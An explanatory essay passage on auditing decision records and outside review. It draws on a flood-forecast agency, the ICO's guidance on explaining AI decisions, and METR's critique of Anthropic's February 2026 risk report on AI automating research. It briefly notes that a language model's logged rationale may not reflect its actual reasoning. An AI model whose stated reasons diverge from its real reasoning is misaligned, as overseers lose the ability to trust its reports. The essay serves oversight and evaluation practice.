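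In a forecast covering the 2026 Spring Festival, the revisions cut the average percentage error during the holiday from 263 to 33 per cent. Over a longer period with four holidays, the revised forecast was more accurate than the original, but its average error was about the same as that of Prophet, a standard forecasting tool, because the gains came mainly within the holidays. All the tests used a single route, and Liao and colleagues did not test whether the log helps people find mistakes. The language model also writes the reasons in the log, so, as with any other rationale, an entry could fail to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

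The agency's log would also need to record who objected, how the officer replied, and the forecast before and after the change. The agents that propose holiday changes are instructed to assign a confidence of only 0.3 to a change supported by nothing but a user's instruction. The agency could assign a similar confidence to a change supported only by a remark from the regional director.

### What outsiders can see

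This procedure assumes that reviewers can read the whole record, but the organisation decides how much to show them. Two examples, one British and one American, differ a good deal in this respect.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations on explaining decisions that AI systems make or support. Its *Documentation* suggests recording where the data came from, which alternative designs the organisation rejected and why, who is responsible at each stage, and how each version of the model differs from the last. *What goes into an explanation?* covers what to tell people, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and whom to contact for a human review. The ICO notes there that knowing the reasons helps someone argue coherently against a decision, and it lists external reviewers among the possible audiences.

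Organisations have considerable freedom in how they follow this advice. The ICO tells them that they may not need to document or provide everything on its list and should avoid giving people commercially sensitive information. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. The guidance has been under review since a new data law in 2025, and Burges Salmon expected a statutory code later in 2026 (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

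The advice also concerns personal data, so it would not cover a river forecast. The challenges it describes come after a decision. An applicant who learns why a bank's software rejected her loan application can contest the rejection, but she had no chance to correct the software's prediction before the decision.

In the American example, Anthropic published a report in February 2026 arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, examined that argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

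METR quoted the claim it was disputing in most of its objections, and graded the objections by their effect on the report's main conclusion. A "significant" issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim without changing that conclusion, while a "critical" one would probably affect it. This is close to ranking objections by whether they could change a decision.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero, so the answers could not show that the risk was very low.

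Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the corrections, with a list of the differences. The second review drops the objections about the missing answer and a missing word. It keeps the objection to the survey's scale, because Anthropic could fix that only by surveying its employees again.

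| Outsider | Can see | May not see |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected by a decision, under the ICO's guidance | Reasons, data used, contact for a human review | Technical detail, commercially sensitive information |
| METR | Survey questions, some internal monitoring results, an internal review | Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, which it received only in summary |
| Reader of METR's review | Each objection with its grade, and notes on where private evidence mattered | The private evidence |

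METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR based its own conclusion partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

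### Secrecy, independence and time

If the dam operator tells the agency in confidence how much inflow would force the gates open, the agency can't publish the figure, but it can publish the likelihood ratio it derived from it and mark the source as withheld. Outside readers can then recalculate the forecast without that ratio and see whether the decision depends on something they can't check. If it does, someone with permission to read the source should review that entry.

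A reviewer can have good access and still lack independence. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. The agency could avoid the problem by having another body choose its reviewers and adding their objections to the record before the officer replies.

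What the author chooses to submit also limits a review. METR examined one section of the February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic in August raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because the original report had left out the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. A reviewer who checks only the entries supplied is unlikely to find an omission like that. Someone also has to ask for the review. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, noted that a trust with the authority to request an outside review had not done so.

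METR took 52 days to deliver its finished reviews, from receiving the private material on 6 March to 27 April, but the relief agency has less than two days. The agency can save time by choosing reviewers before the storm season, agreeing on the costs and the threshold in advance, and using the calculations above to decide which calls to make first. If an objection that could reverse the decision is still open at noon on Friday, the decision-maker must choose anyway, but can do so knowing which unanswered question the choice depends on.

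None of this helps if the agency has already made up its mind. The ICO says the primary aim of explaining an AI-assisted decision is to justify the result to the person affected, and a record written for that purpose will tend to leave out the case against the decision. One sign of such a record is that its writers checked only the inconvenient evidence. Anthropic went back to the five employees whose answers implied more risk, but not to the others, some of whom might also have misread the question. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but rechecking only the answers that implied more risk can only move the result towards less risk.

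The agency's reviewers can look for the same pattern by asking whether the officer rechecked the evidence for a flood as carefully as the evidence against one. They should also compare the times of the frozen record and the first order to the depot. If the crews began loading the trucks on Tuesday, the agency had chosen before the software produced its forecast.
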